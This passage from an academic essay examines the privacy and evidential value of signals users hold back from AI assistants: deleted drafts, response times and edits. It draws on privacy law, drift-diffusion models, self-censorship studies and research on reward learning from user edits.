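| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 |
| Third-party tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

Nine participants who reported high concern about privacy still gave the AI company an average rating of 3.56. This fits Nissenbaum's claim that the recipient matters even when the information stays the same. But each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the advertiser as a recipient or to advertising as a purpose. Some participants also found the idea of third-party tools acting for them too abstract to judge.

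A sample this small can show that regular users have these reactions and why, but not how common the reactions are. Even in a random sample of all users, 14 out of 18 people disliking at least one inference would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 91%. This sample wasn't random. The participants were Americans, mostly fairly young and familiar with AI, and 15 of them used chatbots daily. People who avoid chatbots because they worry about privacy couldn't take part, since the study required a history of use. The 215 ratings came from only 18 people, so they contain less independent evidence than ratings from 215 different people would. Half of the inferences were chosen because the software scored them as sensitive, which probably made discomfort more common than it would be for a typical inference.

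More importantly for deleted text, Monteiro and colleagues tested inferences from messages that people had sent. Participants said they were comfortable with the AI company partly because they had chosen to deal with it and accepted the tradeoff. Someone who deletes a draft hasn't accepted that tradeoff for the draft. They would probably also be surprised that the company had it, and surprise was associated with low comfort. The 3.75 figure therefore doesn't show that people approve of using deleted text.

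In those interviews, only 5 of the 18 gave sensitivity as a reason for thinking that an accurate inference went too far, but it may matter more than that suggests. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), participants judged inferences drawn from their phones. When an inference was accurate and they were less comfortable with it, 65.3% of their explanations mentioned that the information was sensitive or private. Making inferences more accurate doesn't address that complaint.

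### A right to reasonable inferences

Users can object only to inferences they know about, and companies rarely reveal them. In 2019 the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed that companies should have to justify some inferences before drawing them on a large scale. The duty would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The company would have to explain three things:

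- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The third requirement is the evidential question, and the first two are versions of the permission question. A company that wanted to infer unhappiness at work from deleted drafts would struggle with all three, because it would have to explain why text that people chose not to send is a fair source, why someone's feelings about their job are relevant to formatting a CV, and how often the guess is right.

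Wachter and Mittelstadt don't think it is enough for a practice to match what users expect, because a practice can become normal without being justified. This is a useful correction to at least the cruder forms of contextual integrity. If every assistant recorded drafts for ten years, users would come to expect it, but they might have no better reason to accept it than they do now. Wachter and Mittelstadt also say that companies shouldn't be the only ones to assess how invasive their inferences are.

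Their proposal protects withholding less firmly than Marmor's account would. They would treat a person's decision not to send a draft as one consideration among several, so a company could in principle justify using deleted drafts if the expected benefit outweighed the damage to privacy.

Existing EU law has protected inferences about people less than the data recorded about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the recording of data about an identifiable person, including a draft linked to someone's account, whether or not they send it. Wachter and Mittelstadt found in 2019 that people's rights to see, correct and delete personal data were much more limited for inferences, and that the European Court of Justice had left complaints about how an organisation evaluates someone largely to other laws. On that reading, a user would find it easier to make a company delete the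 draft than its guess that they are unhappy at work.

California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences used to build a profile of a consumer as personal information. The state's wiretapping statute, which Munir and colleagues discussed, is aimed at third parties who intercept a communication, so it fits a hidden tracker better than a company recording what users type into its own text box.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which come from someone's body or behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines classify the way a person types as biometric data, but not the text they write. An employer's assistant that inferred distress from pauses in typing could therefore break the ban, while one that inferred it from the words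 of a deleted draft would not. The argument from the send button would support roughly the opposite rule.

### A friend, a shop assistant and a deleted message

The view that a decision to withhold should be respected seems simple to apply when a company secretly records drafts, but it is harder where people routinely pick up on what others don't say.

If a friend asks how work is going, notices you hesitate before you say "fine", and asks whether something is wrong, hardly anyone would call this a violation. A defender of the view can say that you knew your friend could see and hear you, that friends are supposed to notice such things, and that the question still lets you decide whether to talk about it.

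But the friend has used a signal you were trying to suppress, so the defender can't hold that withheld signals are always off limits. The defender has to distinguish using a signal to ask from using it to act. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because even the answer "I'd rather not talk about it" tells the friend a good deal, and a tactful friend sometimes notices and doesn't ask. If asking is acceptable, it might also be acceptable for an assistant to ask about the deleted question. The defender would then have to argue that you know your friend can see your face, whereas you thought nobody had the draft. That difference is real, but it would disappear once the company announced that it reads drafts.

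The shop assistant is a stranger with something to sell. When a customer winces at the price of a coat, the assistant brings out a cheaper one. The defender can appeal to custom here, because customers know that staff watch them, and they can see who is watching. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras, which remove this reciprocity because the people on film can't see who is looking. The assistant will also have forgotten the wince by the evening. Wachter and Mittelstadt take from other scholars the example of a shopping trolley that suggests products according to how fast the customer pushes it. The trolley would serve much the same purpose as the assistant, but few customers would know that it was tracking their speed.

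The defence is weakest when the customer's and the assistant's interests conflict. Suppose the customer loves the coat but pretends to be indifferent in order to bargain, and the assistant sees through this and refuses to lower the price. The customer deliberately withheld the signal, and the assistant used it against them. The assistant seems to have done something wrong if what matters is people's authority over how they present themselves, but not if what matters is the norms of the setting, because reading faces is part of bargaining. Defenders of withholding usually rely on both ideas, and here they have to choose. Most people would probably side with the norms, which suggests that the authority is weaker than its defenders claim, or that it applies more to what people say than to what their faces show.

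In the last case, a user types that they want to die, deletes the message, and asks for a recipe. A strict defender would say that the assistant should answer only the recipe question. Few people could accept that if a life were at stake, and contextual integrity doesn't require it, since Nissenbaum allows a setting's purposes to override someone's wishes. A moderate defender could allow the assistant to show a helpline number but forbid the company to store the message, train on it or tell anyone else.

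Alerting others to a person's distress without consent has gone badly before. Rumbold and Wilson describe Samaritans Radar, an app that a British suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress, without telling the people it monitored or asking their consent. The charity argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but it suspended the app after protests and withdrew it for good nine days after the launch. People would presumably object even more to having their deleted words monitored than their published posts.

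The moderate answer, which makes an exception for emergencies, requires the company to read everything that people delete, because the assistant can't recognise a dangerous draft without checking all the others. It would also produce many false alarms. Say that 100 out of a million deleted drafts come from people in real danger, and that the software detects 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. That might be good enough for displaying a phone number, which would do almost no harm to a user flagged by mistake, but not for calling the police.

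A defender could try to avoid the problem by proposing that software check drafts on the user's own device, so that nothing reaches the company, or that users be asked in advance whether they want such a check. Checking on the device seems better, because people at risk may not think to opt in. But the software would still read what the person decided not to send and act on it. A defender who accepts this can no longer claim that withheld signals are always off limits, and has to say how serious a danger must be, and how good the evidence, before a system may use one.

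## What hesitation reveals about a preference

Suppose two users both pick the short CV summary over the detailed one, the first after two seconds and the second after ten. Their recorded choices are identical. If the slower user nearly always has the weaker preference, economists who count only choices are discarding useful data, and experiments can measure how much. If people are slow for too many other reasons, those economists lose little. Researchers who treat all behaviour as evidence, however, risk inferring a preference from a pause that had some other cause.

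### Easier choices are faster

People choose faster when one option is clearly better. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), traces this finding to experiments more than a century ago in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two numbers was larger. The finding also holds for matters of taste, such as favourite colours.

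Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether people choose more slowly when they are closer to indifferent. They used gambles, choices between money now and more money later, and choices about dividing money with a stranger. They estimated a trait, such as impatience, from each person's choices and worked out which questions should leave that person indifferent. In every dataset, response times peaked at those questions.

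Slow choices were also less stable. In two of the experiments, people answered every question twice. When choosing between money now and money later, they took a median of 1.36 seconds over choices they later reversed and 1.17 seconds over those they repeated. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. Gul and Pesendorfer should accept pauses as evidence here, because they help predict what people will choose.

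People take longest to choose between options they value almost equally, even though the least depends on those choices. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) built a model in which people don't waste valuable time on choices that don't matter, and acknowledged that this slowness appears to contradict it. People are probably slow because they don't know in advance that the options are nearly equal, and discovering this takes longer than recognising a clear favourite.

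### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes how hesitation could reveal the strength of a preference. Someone comparing replies A and B gathers evidence, which starts at zero and drifts at an average rate μ, the utility of A minus the utility of B. Random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks A if the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B if it reaches −a. In a near-tie, the evidence wanders and usually takes longer to reach a barrier than when the person has a clear favourite. A more cautious person has a higher a, so they wait for more evidence before choosing.

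Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version with one unit of noise per unit of time. If we code a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1, the averages over many picks are

mean choice = tanh(aμ)

mean time = (a/μ) tanh(aμ)

mean choice / mean time = μ/a.

The function tanh runs from −1 to +1 and flattens out at both ends. When μ is zero, the mean time is a². The share of people picking A is 1/(1 + exp(−2aμ)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by 2a. With a = 1, the model gives:

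| μ | Share picking A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |

When μ rises from 2 to 3, the share picking A hardly changes because nearly everyone already picks it, but the mean decision time falls by about 30%. With 100 picks for each pair, an engineer could usually tell from the times which preference was stronger, but often couldn't tell from the choices.

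A single response time is much weaker evidence. In this model, response times average 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.74 at μ = 0.5, and 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.32 at μ = 2, so the two ranges overlap heavily. Someone with a weak preference may pick quickly because noise happened to push the evidence to a barrier early.

Comparing different people is also risky. Someone with caution a = 2 and preference strength μ = 1 picks A 98.2% of the time, as often as someone with a = 1 and μ = 2, but takes four times as long on average. The first person's preference is half as strong, but their ratio of choice to time is a quarter as large because they are also more cautious.

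### When the shape of the noise is unknown

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise, and a wrong assumption can reverse the conclusion about which option someone prefers. Suppose someone prefers tea by 1 unit of utility on 60 mornings out of 100, and prefers coffee by 3 units on the other 40. They choose tea more often, but coffee is better for them on average, by (40 × 3 − 60 × 1)/100 = 0.6 units. An economist who assumed the noise was symmetric would wrongly conclude that they prefer tea on average.

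Response times can expose this mistake. If stronger preferences produce faster choices, this person will choose coffee quickly and tea slowly. If the coffee choices are not much faster than the tea choices, the preference for coffee, when it occurs, can't be much stronger than the preference for tea, so tea must be at least as good on average.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let p be the probability that a person picks x over y. Let F_x(t) be the share of their picks of x that they make within time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. If

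F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F_x(t) at every t,

then x is at least as good as y on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler way to put the condition. Whatever time limit we set, the person must have picked x within it at least as often as y.

Suppose p = 0.6, so that p/(1 − p) = 1.5. Out of 100 choices, the person picks x 60 times and y 40 times, and the picks made within each limit might be:

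| Time limit | Passing case: picks of x | Passing case: picks of y | Failing case: picks of x | Failing case: picks of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 18 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 seconds | 42 | 32 | 42 | 36 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the passing case, the person makes 30% of their picks of x and 40% of their picks of y within two seconds. The picks of y are faster, but 40% is below 1.5 × 30% = 45%. If the condition also holds at all the times in between, x is at least as good as y. In the failing case, the shares are 20% and 50%, and 50% is above 1.5 × 20% = 30%.

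The test either confirms the majority choice or gives no answer, so failing it doesn't show that y is better. It can never show that the option people pick less often is better, because the other option always has more picks when there is no time limit. But the test needs much weaker assumptions than the drift-diffusion model. The main one is that a larger difference in utility at the moment of choice always means a faster choice, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't need to know how much faster.

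If we further assume that the noise is symmetric, response times can also predict choices between options that a person has never compared. Suppose someone picks crisps over an apple quickly, and nuts over an apple slowly. They then prefer crisps to the apple more strongly than they prefer nuts to it, so they should pick crisps over nuts. Their choices alone would show only that they prefer both to the apple.

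The method measures how quickly a person picks a snack as the time within which they have picked it in half of all trials. If they pick crisps over the apple in 80 of 100 trials, this is the time within which they made the fastest 50 of those picks. On an existing dataset of snack choices, the method predicted 80.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tried the method on two datasets of choices between lotteries. It predicted 76% and 72% of new choices correctly, while the best standard method reached 60% and 59%. The standard methods also assume a formula for people's attitude to risk, so the gap doesn't measure what response times alone contribute. When the researchers made a stronger assumption about noise to predict how often people would choose each lottery, the method no longer did consistently better.

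The method also requires people to make the same choice many times. In the lottery experiments, participants faced each pair at least a dozen times, but users of a chat assistant rarely compare the same two replies twice.

### Response times in reward models

A developer training a reward model usually has only one or a few picks for each pair of replies, and so has to pool information across similar pairs. Sawarni and colleagues start from the ratio of mean choice to mean time. To use it, a developer must estimate the average time for each kind of pair, and any error in that estimate goes straight into the reward. Their solution is a loss function that limits the damage. With a = 1, minimising it for a single kind of pair gives

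estimated difference = [mean choice − (mean time − t) × r₀] / t,

where t is the developer's estimate of the average time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the difference, from choices alone.

Suppose the true difference is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. The developer's estimate of the mean time is 10% too high, at 0.530, and the rough first estimate of the difference is 1.8. The simple ratio gives 0.964/0.530, or 1.82. The corrected formula gives 1.98, because its error depends on the product of the two mistakes, which are both fairly small.

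The loss did well in simulations. In one, the researchers raised the barrier a from 0.5 to 2.5, which makes choices more nearly unanimous. The mean squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 with choices alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 with response times. But every experiment used simulated times. Even a test on real images replaced people with a scoring model and generated both choices and times from the drift-diffusion model. The results therefore show that the method works if people decide as the model assumes, and that assumption is in doubt.

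*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups such as the comparisons made by one rater. It sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in score. It also ends each list with an item whose difference is fixed at zero, which trains the model to score the reply the rater picked above the other.

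Suppose a rater decides one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the reward model's score differences are 1.7 for the fast comparison and 0.5 for the slow one, the formula gives the observed order a probability of 42%. Swapping the two differences lowers the probability to 17%, so training favours the first set of scores. With only one comparison in the list, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry.

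ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data, but this figure also comes from simulated response times. The simulation made some raters slower than others, and a version of ResponseRank that put all the raters into one list did only slightly better than Bradley-Terry.

The method did poorly with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues tried it on a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers had compared replies from language models. They suggest that the times were uninformative because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. This is plausible, and researchers could test it using a dataset with a simpler task.

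Agreement between raters worked much better. Each comparison had four ratings, and using the level of agreement to measure the strength of a preference raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Using agreement also matched the standard method's score with about 30% fewer pairs. This result is consistent with the view of economists who count only choices, because agreement is measured from choices. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

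Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) provide the best evidence for using real response times in reward learning, in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They trained a model to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining for each person. They tested it on simulated people and on 42 real people who had chosen between pairs of foods. "Familiar" people had preferences like those in the training data. The results for real people are based on 16 example choices each.

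| People | Accuracy from choices | Accuracy from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, unfamiliar | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real, familiar | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real, unfamiliar | 63.1% | 70.5% |

For real people the model had never seen, ignoring response times lowered performance by about 7 percentage points. With only four examples, the drop was about 2 points. The gain from using response times is much smaller for real people than for simulated ones, as we would expect if real response times have causes that the simulation leaves out. Sun and colleagues concede that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

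Learning only from people's choices has a measurable disadvantage when the choices are simple ones between foods, where there is little to read. This work has not shown a similar disadvantage for comparisons of long replies, which are what developers mostly collect.

### Other reasons for being slow

Reading time is the most obvious problem with measuring hesitation. At four words a second, two 300-word replies take two and a half minutes to read. Forty extra words add ten seconds, while the choices that Konovalov and Krajbich studied took one to three seconds on average. The drift-diffusion model can treat reading as a fixed delay before evidence starts to accumulate, but with text the delay depends on what the person is reading and how much they skip.

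People may answer slowly because they are distracted, or quickly because they are careless. A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would count a hurried pick between two unread replies among the rater's strongest, whereas Bernheim and Rangel would have grounds to discard it.

High stakes can also slow people down. Someone with a good job offer may think about it for a week while leaning strongly towards accepting. In the drift-diffusion model, this person has a high barrier, and an engineer who assumed an ordinary barrier would take the week as a sign of a weak preference.

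Hesitation is harder to interpret when it comes from moral conflict. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to a dying relative and has to choose between a frank draft and a gentler one that leaves out a painful truth. They may be slow to choose because honesty and kindness matter almost equally to them. The model would correctly treat this as a near-tie, but the user isn't indifferent in the everyday sense. They care a great deal about both, and would probably object if the assistant took their hesitation as permission to decide for them next time.

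Shame can break the main assumption behind the theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. Suppose an assistant repeatedly offers someone either general budgeting advice or help with gambling debts. They pick budgeting 60 times out of 100, preferring it only slightly each time. The other 40 times, they badly want help with the debts. Without shame, they would pick that help quickly, and the test would rightly be inconclusive. But if embarrassment makes them hesitate for several seconds before each of those 40 picks, the data could pass the test. The economist would then conclude that budgeting advice is at least as good for them, although help with the debts is better on average.

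Comparing a person only with themselves removes lasting differences in reading speed, age, caution and equipment, which is why Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by rater. It doesn't remove causes of hesitation that change from one question to the next. An engineer can also sort comparisons by length and allow for people speeding up with practice. Shame is harder to account for, because the engineer would need to know which topics embarrass each user, and people tend not to volunteer that.

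### Strength and direction

A response time can show how strong a preference is without showing which option the person prefers. Konovalov and Krajbich give the example of Anne and Bob, who can each have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both choose the $40, Anne after 5 seconds and Bob after 10. Anne is probably more patient than Bob. But if we had seen only the times, her quick answer could equally have come from a strong preference for the $25.

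Even one response time can add information to a choice. In one experiment, 61 people began with the same gamble, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Forty-four turned it down, and that choice alone couldn't distinguish between them. Those who took longer to refuse tended to be less averse to losses across the whole experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. That is useful for comparing groups, but ranking two particular people by their response times would often put them in the wrong order.

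Response times alone can sometimes show which option a person prefers, given several related questions. If the later payment rises from $40 to $50, someone who favours waiting finds the choice easier and speeds up, while someone who favours the money now finds it harder and slows down. Konovalov and Krajbich estimated people's preferences from the questions each person answered most slowly, without looking at the answers. These estimates correlated with estimates from choices at between 0.44 and 0.71. But the researchers had designed each question to mark a point on a scale, such as impatience, and an ordinary conversation with an assistant has no such scale.

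These results also bear on whether a system may use response times. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that when nearly everyone in a community supports one candidate, a long time in the voting booth may suggest dissent, even though the ballot is secret. Likewise, a user who gives the socially expected answer after a long pause may reveal a doubt they had decided not to mention. They could hide it by controlling how long they take to answer, but only if they knew that someone was timing them.

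The pause before someone deletes an unsent "should I quit my job?" is also most informative when considered together with the choice to delete it. If the person paused for much longer than they usually do before deleting a draft, they may have come close to sending it. That would be weak evidence about how much they wanted to ask, and even weaker evidence about whether they want to leave the job.

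## What deleted drafts and undone actions reveal

Someone who types "should I quit my job?" and then deletes it gives conflicting evidence about whether they wanted to ask. An engineer who wants to learn from the episode has to decide whether the typing or the deletion better reflects what the person wanted.

If typing the draft is a better guide to what the person wants than deleting it, that supports the researchers who treat all behaviour as evidence, because the draft contains something that the person's later messages leave out. If the deletion is the better guide, a system that learns only from what people send loses little. That would support the economists who count only choices, and also the privacy theorists, since respecting a decision to withhold would reduce accuracy only slightly. Behavioural economists would want to know which act the person performed under better conditions,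 and they can't assume it was the later one.

### How often people abandon what they type

The largest study of abandoned drafts comes from Facebook. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, followed 3.9 million users in the US and UK for 17 days in July 2012. Code in each user's browser noticed when they typed at least five characters into a box for posts or comments, and counted the text as censored if they hadn't shared it ten minutes later. The browser told Facebook only that this had happened, and did not send the words. (As Slate pointed out in 2013, the same code could have sent them.)

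In those 17 days, 71% of users abandoned something at least once, including 33% of the posts they started and 13% of the comments. The measure is rough, because it also counted people who were interrupted and posted after eleven minutes. Das and Kramer concede that such false positives probably inflate the rates. Without the text, they also couldn't tell whether an abandoned draft was a joke or a confession.

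Das and Kramer could see where people had been typing, and found that users abandoned 38% of posts to groups and 34% of status updates, but only 25% of posts on a friend's timeline. They suggest that people hold back when they can't picture who will read a post, as with a status update, or when they doubt that it fits a narrow topic, as in a group. They added the second explanation after seeing the results. They had expected people who picked their audience more carefully to hold back less, but members of many groups held back more.

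People with more separate circles of friends also abandoned more posts, even after controlling for privacy settings. This fits with people deleting posts because of who might read them. But these are correlations, and people write different things in different places, so content may explain some of the variation.

Asking people why they held back gives better evidence about reasons, though from far fewer people. In *The Post that Wasn't*, Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues (2013) had 18 Facebook users send a text message whenever they thought of posting something and decided not to. After a week, the researchers interviewed them about 122 of these unposted items. In 34% of cases, they held back because the post didn't fit how they wanted to come across. Avoiding an argument, avoiding offence, fear of being boring, and inconvenience were each a reason in about a fifth of cases. One woman decided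 not to post about a fight with her boyfriend because she thought it sounded "grumpy", but she would have told a few close friends.

In a study of self-censorship, participants said they would probably have shared 60 of the 122 items they had held back, or 49%, if they could have chosen exactly who saw them. So people who hold something back often still want to say it, but not to everyone who would see it. The figure is shaky because the researchers recruited people who held back often, one participant supplied 24 of the items, and the question was hypothetical. Participants may also have withheld their most embarrassing items from the study.

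Some of these reasons hardly apply to a chat assistant. Users don't need to worry that a message will bore it or start a family argument. They may still worry that an employer will read the conversation, or dislike seeing the question in their chat history.

Public posts that people later delete are even harder to interpret. Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues collected 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users over one week for *Tweets are forever* (2013). Many deletions on Twitter have ordinary causes, such as typos and rephrasing. Others reflect regret. Sleeper and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook users regretted posts partly because the wrong people had seen them. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) describes accounts that delete tweets to abuse the platform without detection, and lists correcting mistakes and protecting privacy among the legitimate reasons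 for deletion. A system that treated every deletion as regret would misinterpret typo corrections and deletions by spammers.

Deleting a post also differs from deleting a draft because the post has already had readers. Someone who deletes a tweet after twenty angry replies is responding to how readers reacted, which nobody can know when deleting an unsent question.

### Four reasons for taking words back

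People may delete a draft or undo an action because they made a slip, changed their mind, feared an audience, or did not want to be the kind of person who says such things. These causes can look identical in a log, but separating them helps preference learning because they imply different things about what the person wants.

Sometimes a person deletes text because it was a slip. If they mistyped a word, the retraction is plainly a better guide to what they want than the original text, because they want the corrected version. If they typed the question about quitting into the wrong window, they may well want to discuss it, but with someone else. Slips are usually recognizable because people delete the text almost at once and often retype nearly the same words.

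A person may delete a draft because they have changed their mind and no longer want an answer, in which case an assistant that acts on the draft will offer unwanted help. But writing a question down sometimes answers it. Someone may delete "should I quit my job?" because seeing it written made them realise they had already decided to quit, and the subject then matters to them more than ever. An engineer could check for a change of mind by offering the same help later, in private. A person who has lost interest will turn it down and won't come back to the question.

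**Fear of an audience.** Someone who deletes a question for fear of who might see it still wants the answer. The draft is better evidence of what they want to know, while the deletion is better evidence of who they are willing to let find out. A company could test for this fear by changing only the audience, for example by giving a random half of its users a private-mode button next to the text box. If users without the button abandoned 30% of their drafts and users with it abandoned 20%, the audience would explain about a third of the abandoned drafts in the first group. The company would need only a yes-or-no count of abandoned drafts, like the one Das and Kramer used, and wouldn't have to read any of them.

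This estimate could easily be too low. Some users won't believe that private mode is private, and Das and Kramer offer similar distrust as one reason Facebook's audience tools didn't stop people from holding back. The button may also prompt other users to worry. The experiment estimates a share for the whole group, so it can't show why any particular person deleted a question.

Suppose someone drafts a request for help wording a cruel message to a former partner, then deletes it because they don't want to be someone who sends such things. They want to send the message, but they also want not to act on that desire. An assistant that learned from the draft and offered cutting phrases would be serving the desire the person had just decided not to act on.

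Someone who deletes a request to resist an urge would delete it in private mode too, which distinguishes this cause from fear of an audience. Private mode doesn't distinguish it from a change of mind, but repetition might, because urges tend to come back. An engineer could also ask whether the person would like the assistant to refuse such requests in future, since someone who has simply lost interest would have little reason to want that. This is close to the test for compulsive consumption that Gul and Pesendorfer proposed.

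Sleeper and colleagues' interviews suggest that this cause is real but smaller than it looks. Participants would have shared slightly over half of the items they held back because of how they wanted to come across, if they could have reached the right audience. Much of what sounds like concern about character was therefore concern about particular readers. The rest may include posts that people didn't want to have written at all, and some that just seemed silly.

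The choice-only reading, that the person preferred not to send the draft, is true whichever of the four causes led to the deletion. Researchers who treat all behaviour as evidence need the extra observations to learn anything about the job, because their Bayes calculation depends on how often people delete for each reason. Most of those observations come from offering people something or asking them, not from recording their typing in more detail.

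### Are second thoughts better?

Perhaps an engineer could ignore the causes and rely on a general rule that second thoughts are better than first ones. The best evidence for this rule comes from exams. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues describe a check of 1,561 psychology students' multiple-choice exams, in which the students had changed 3,291 answers. Of these changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. They also cite a review of 33 studies, none of which found that changing answers left people worse off.

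When students change an exam answer, the new answer is right more often than not, but most students believe the opposite. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) argues that people regret abandoning a right answer more than sticking with a wrong one, and so remember it better. In a later experiment, described in PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, students marked each answer as known or guessed during a real exam. Their revisions, too, were usually right.

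Students mostly change answers they have come to doubt, so these figures don't show that second answers are better in general. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues partly addressed this by letting people who were unsure give two answers and mark which came first. People did worse when they stuck with their first answer.

This carries over only partly to deleted drafts. A student wants both answers to be right, and the second benefits from more thought about the same question. Someone who deletes a draft may have stopped thinking about the question and started thinking about who might read it. Thinking more about readers doesn't make the deletion a better answer to whether they should quit.

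Exam answers can be checked against an answer sheet. Some retractions can be checked in a similar way, such as those that fix a misspelt name or a wrong date, and in these cases the later version is probably better for the same reason that changed exam answers are. There is no correct answer against which to check the deletion of "should I quit my job?" Asking the person a month later whether they were glad they deleted it would only add a third reaction to choose between.

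Reflection can also mislead people about their own preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices between pairs of situations in which they might want help with a draft. Their choices depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take and hardly at all on how urgent it was, but when asked what mattered, they ranked urgency first. A system built on what people said predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for one built on what they chose. The gap is small, and explaining one's choices in general differs from reconsidering a particular choice, but the result is a reason not to assume that the more considered response is always more accurate.

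### Editing and undoing the assistant's work

People also reject the assistant's own work, as when a programmer undoes a suggested change or the person with the CV rewrites the summary it drafted. This is much closer to a correction than a deleted question is, because the person can see the rejected version, usually replaces it with a better one, and has to use the result. They are also unlikely to be hiding anything, since the assistant wrote the text.

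*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn from such edits without retraining the model. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". The software stores this description with a numerical summary of the document. For each new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. The user can read and change the description, which turns a guess about their edits into an expressed preference.

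In tests of the method, GPT-4 played a user whose hidden tastes depended on the type of document. Compared with no learning, the best versions reduced the amount of editing by 32% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than learning nothing. An assistant that sees someone cut the jokes from a CV shouldn't conclude that they want no jokes in a birthday message.

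*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from an edit. An engineer can treat the edited text as an example to imitate, as the winner in a comparison with the original, or as a measure of how bad the original was. Imitation works if people fix everything, but when they fix only the worst part, the edited text is still not what they want, even though it is better than the original.

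Misra and colleagues simulated both kinds of user. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do on summaries after training, relative to summary length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 |
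| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation helped a lot with thorough edits and hardly at all with partial ones. Combining the methods did best on summaries, but on emails it did no better than DPO alone.

Their theory for the comparison method assumes that, for any two versions A and B,

The chance of editing A into B, divided by the chance of editing B into A, equals how often an ideal assistant would write B divided by how often it would write A.

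This allows for lazy users, as long as they are equally lazy about lengthening and shortening. Real users may not be, because cutting is easier than writing. Suppose someone likes a long and a short summary equally, but shortens the long one 20% of the time and lengthens the short one only 5% of the time. The formula would imply that an ideal assistant writes the short one four times as often.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested simplified versions of these methods for learning from edits on real people. With simulated users, learning from edits helped after a single round. With 30 people, one method produced no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other did, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be cutting sentences with little rephrasing. Gröner and Chiou are reluctant to call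 that a success. How much people edited was also only weakly related to how suitable they had rated the summary (correlation −0.32).

People who edit an assistant's draft also tend to stay close to it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write things like wedding vows and apologies, sometimes alone and sometimes by editing a model's draft. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the results were still closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote unaided. Training a model on these edits would therefore partly reinforce its own style.

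This may not misrepresent what people want. Baumler and colleagues' participants felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their own writing did. They may have settled for the draft, or they may not care about the difference that the software measured. One response is to learn from text that people write themselves. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, a 2026 paper on a different method, a successor to Gao and colleagues' work called PROSE does this, inferring richer preferences from samples the user supplies.

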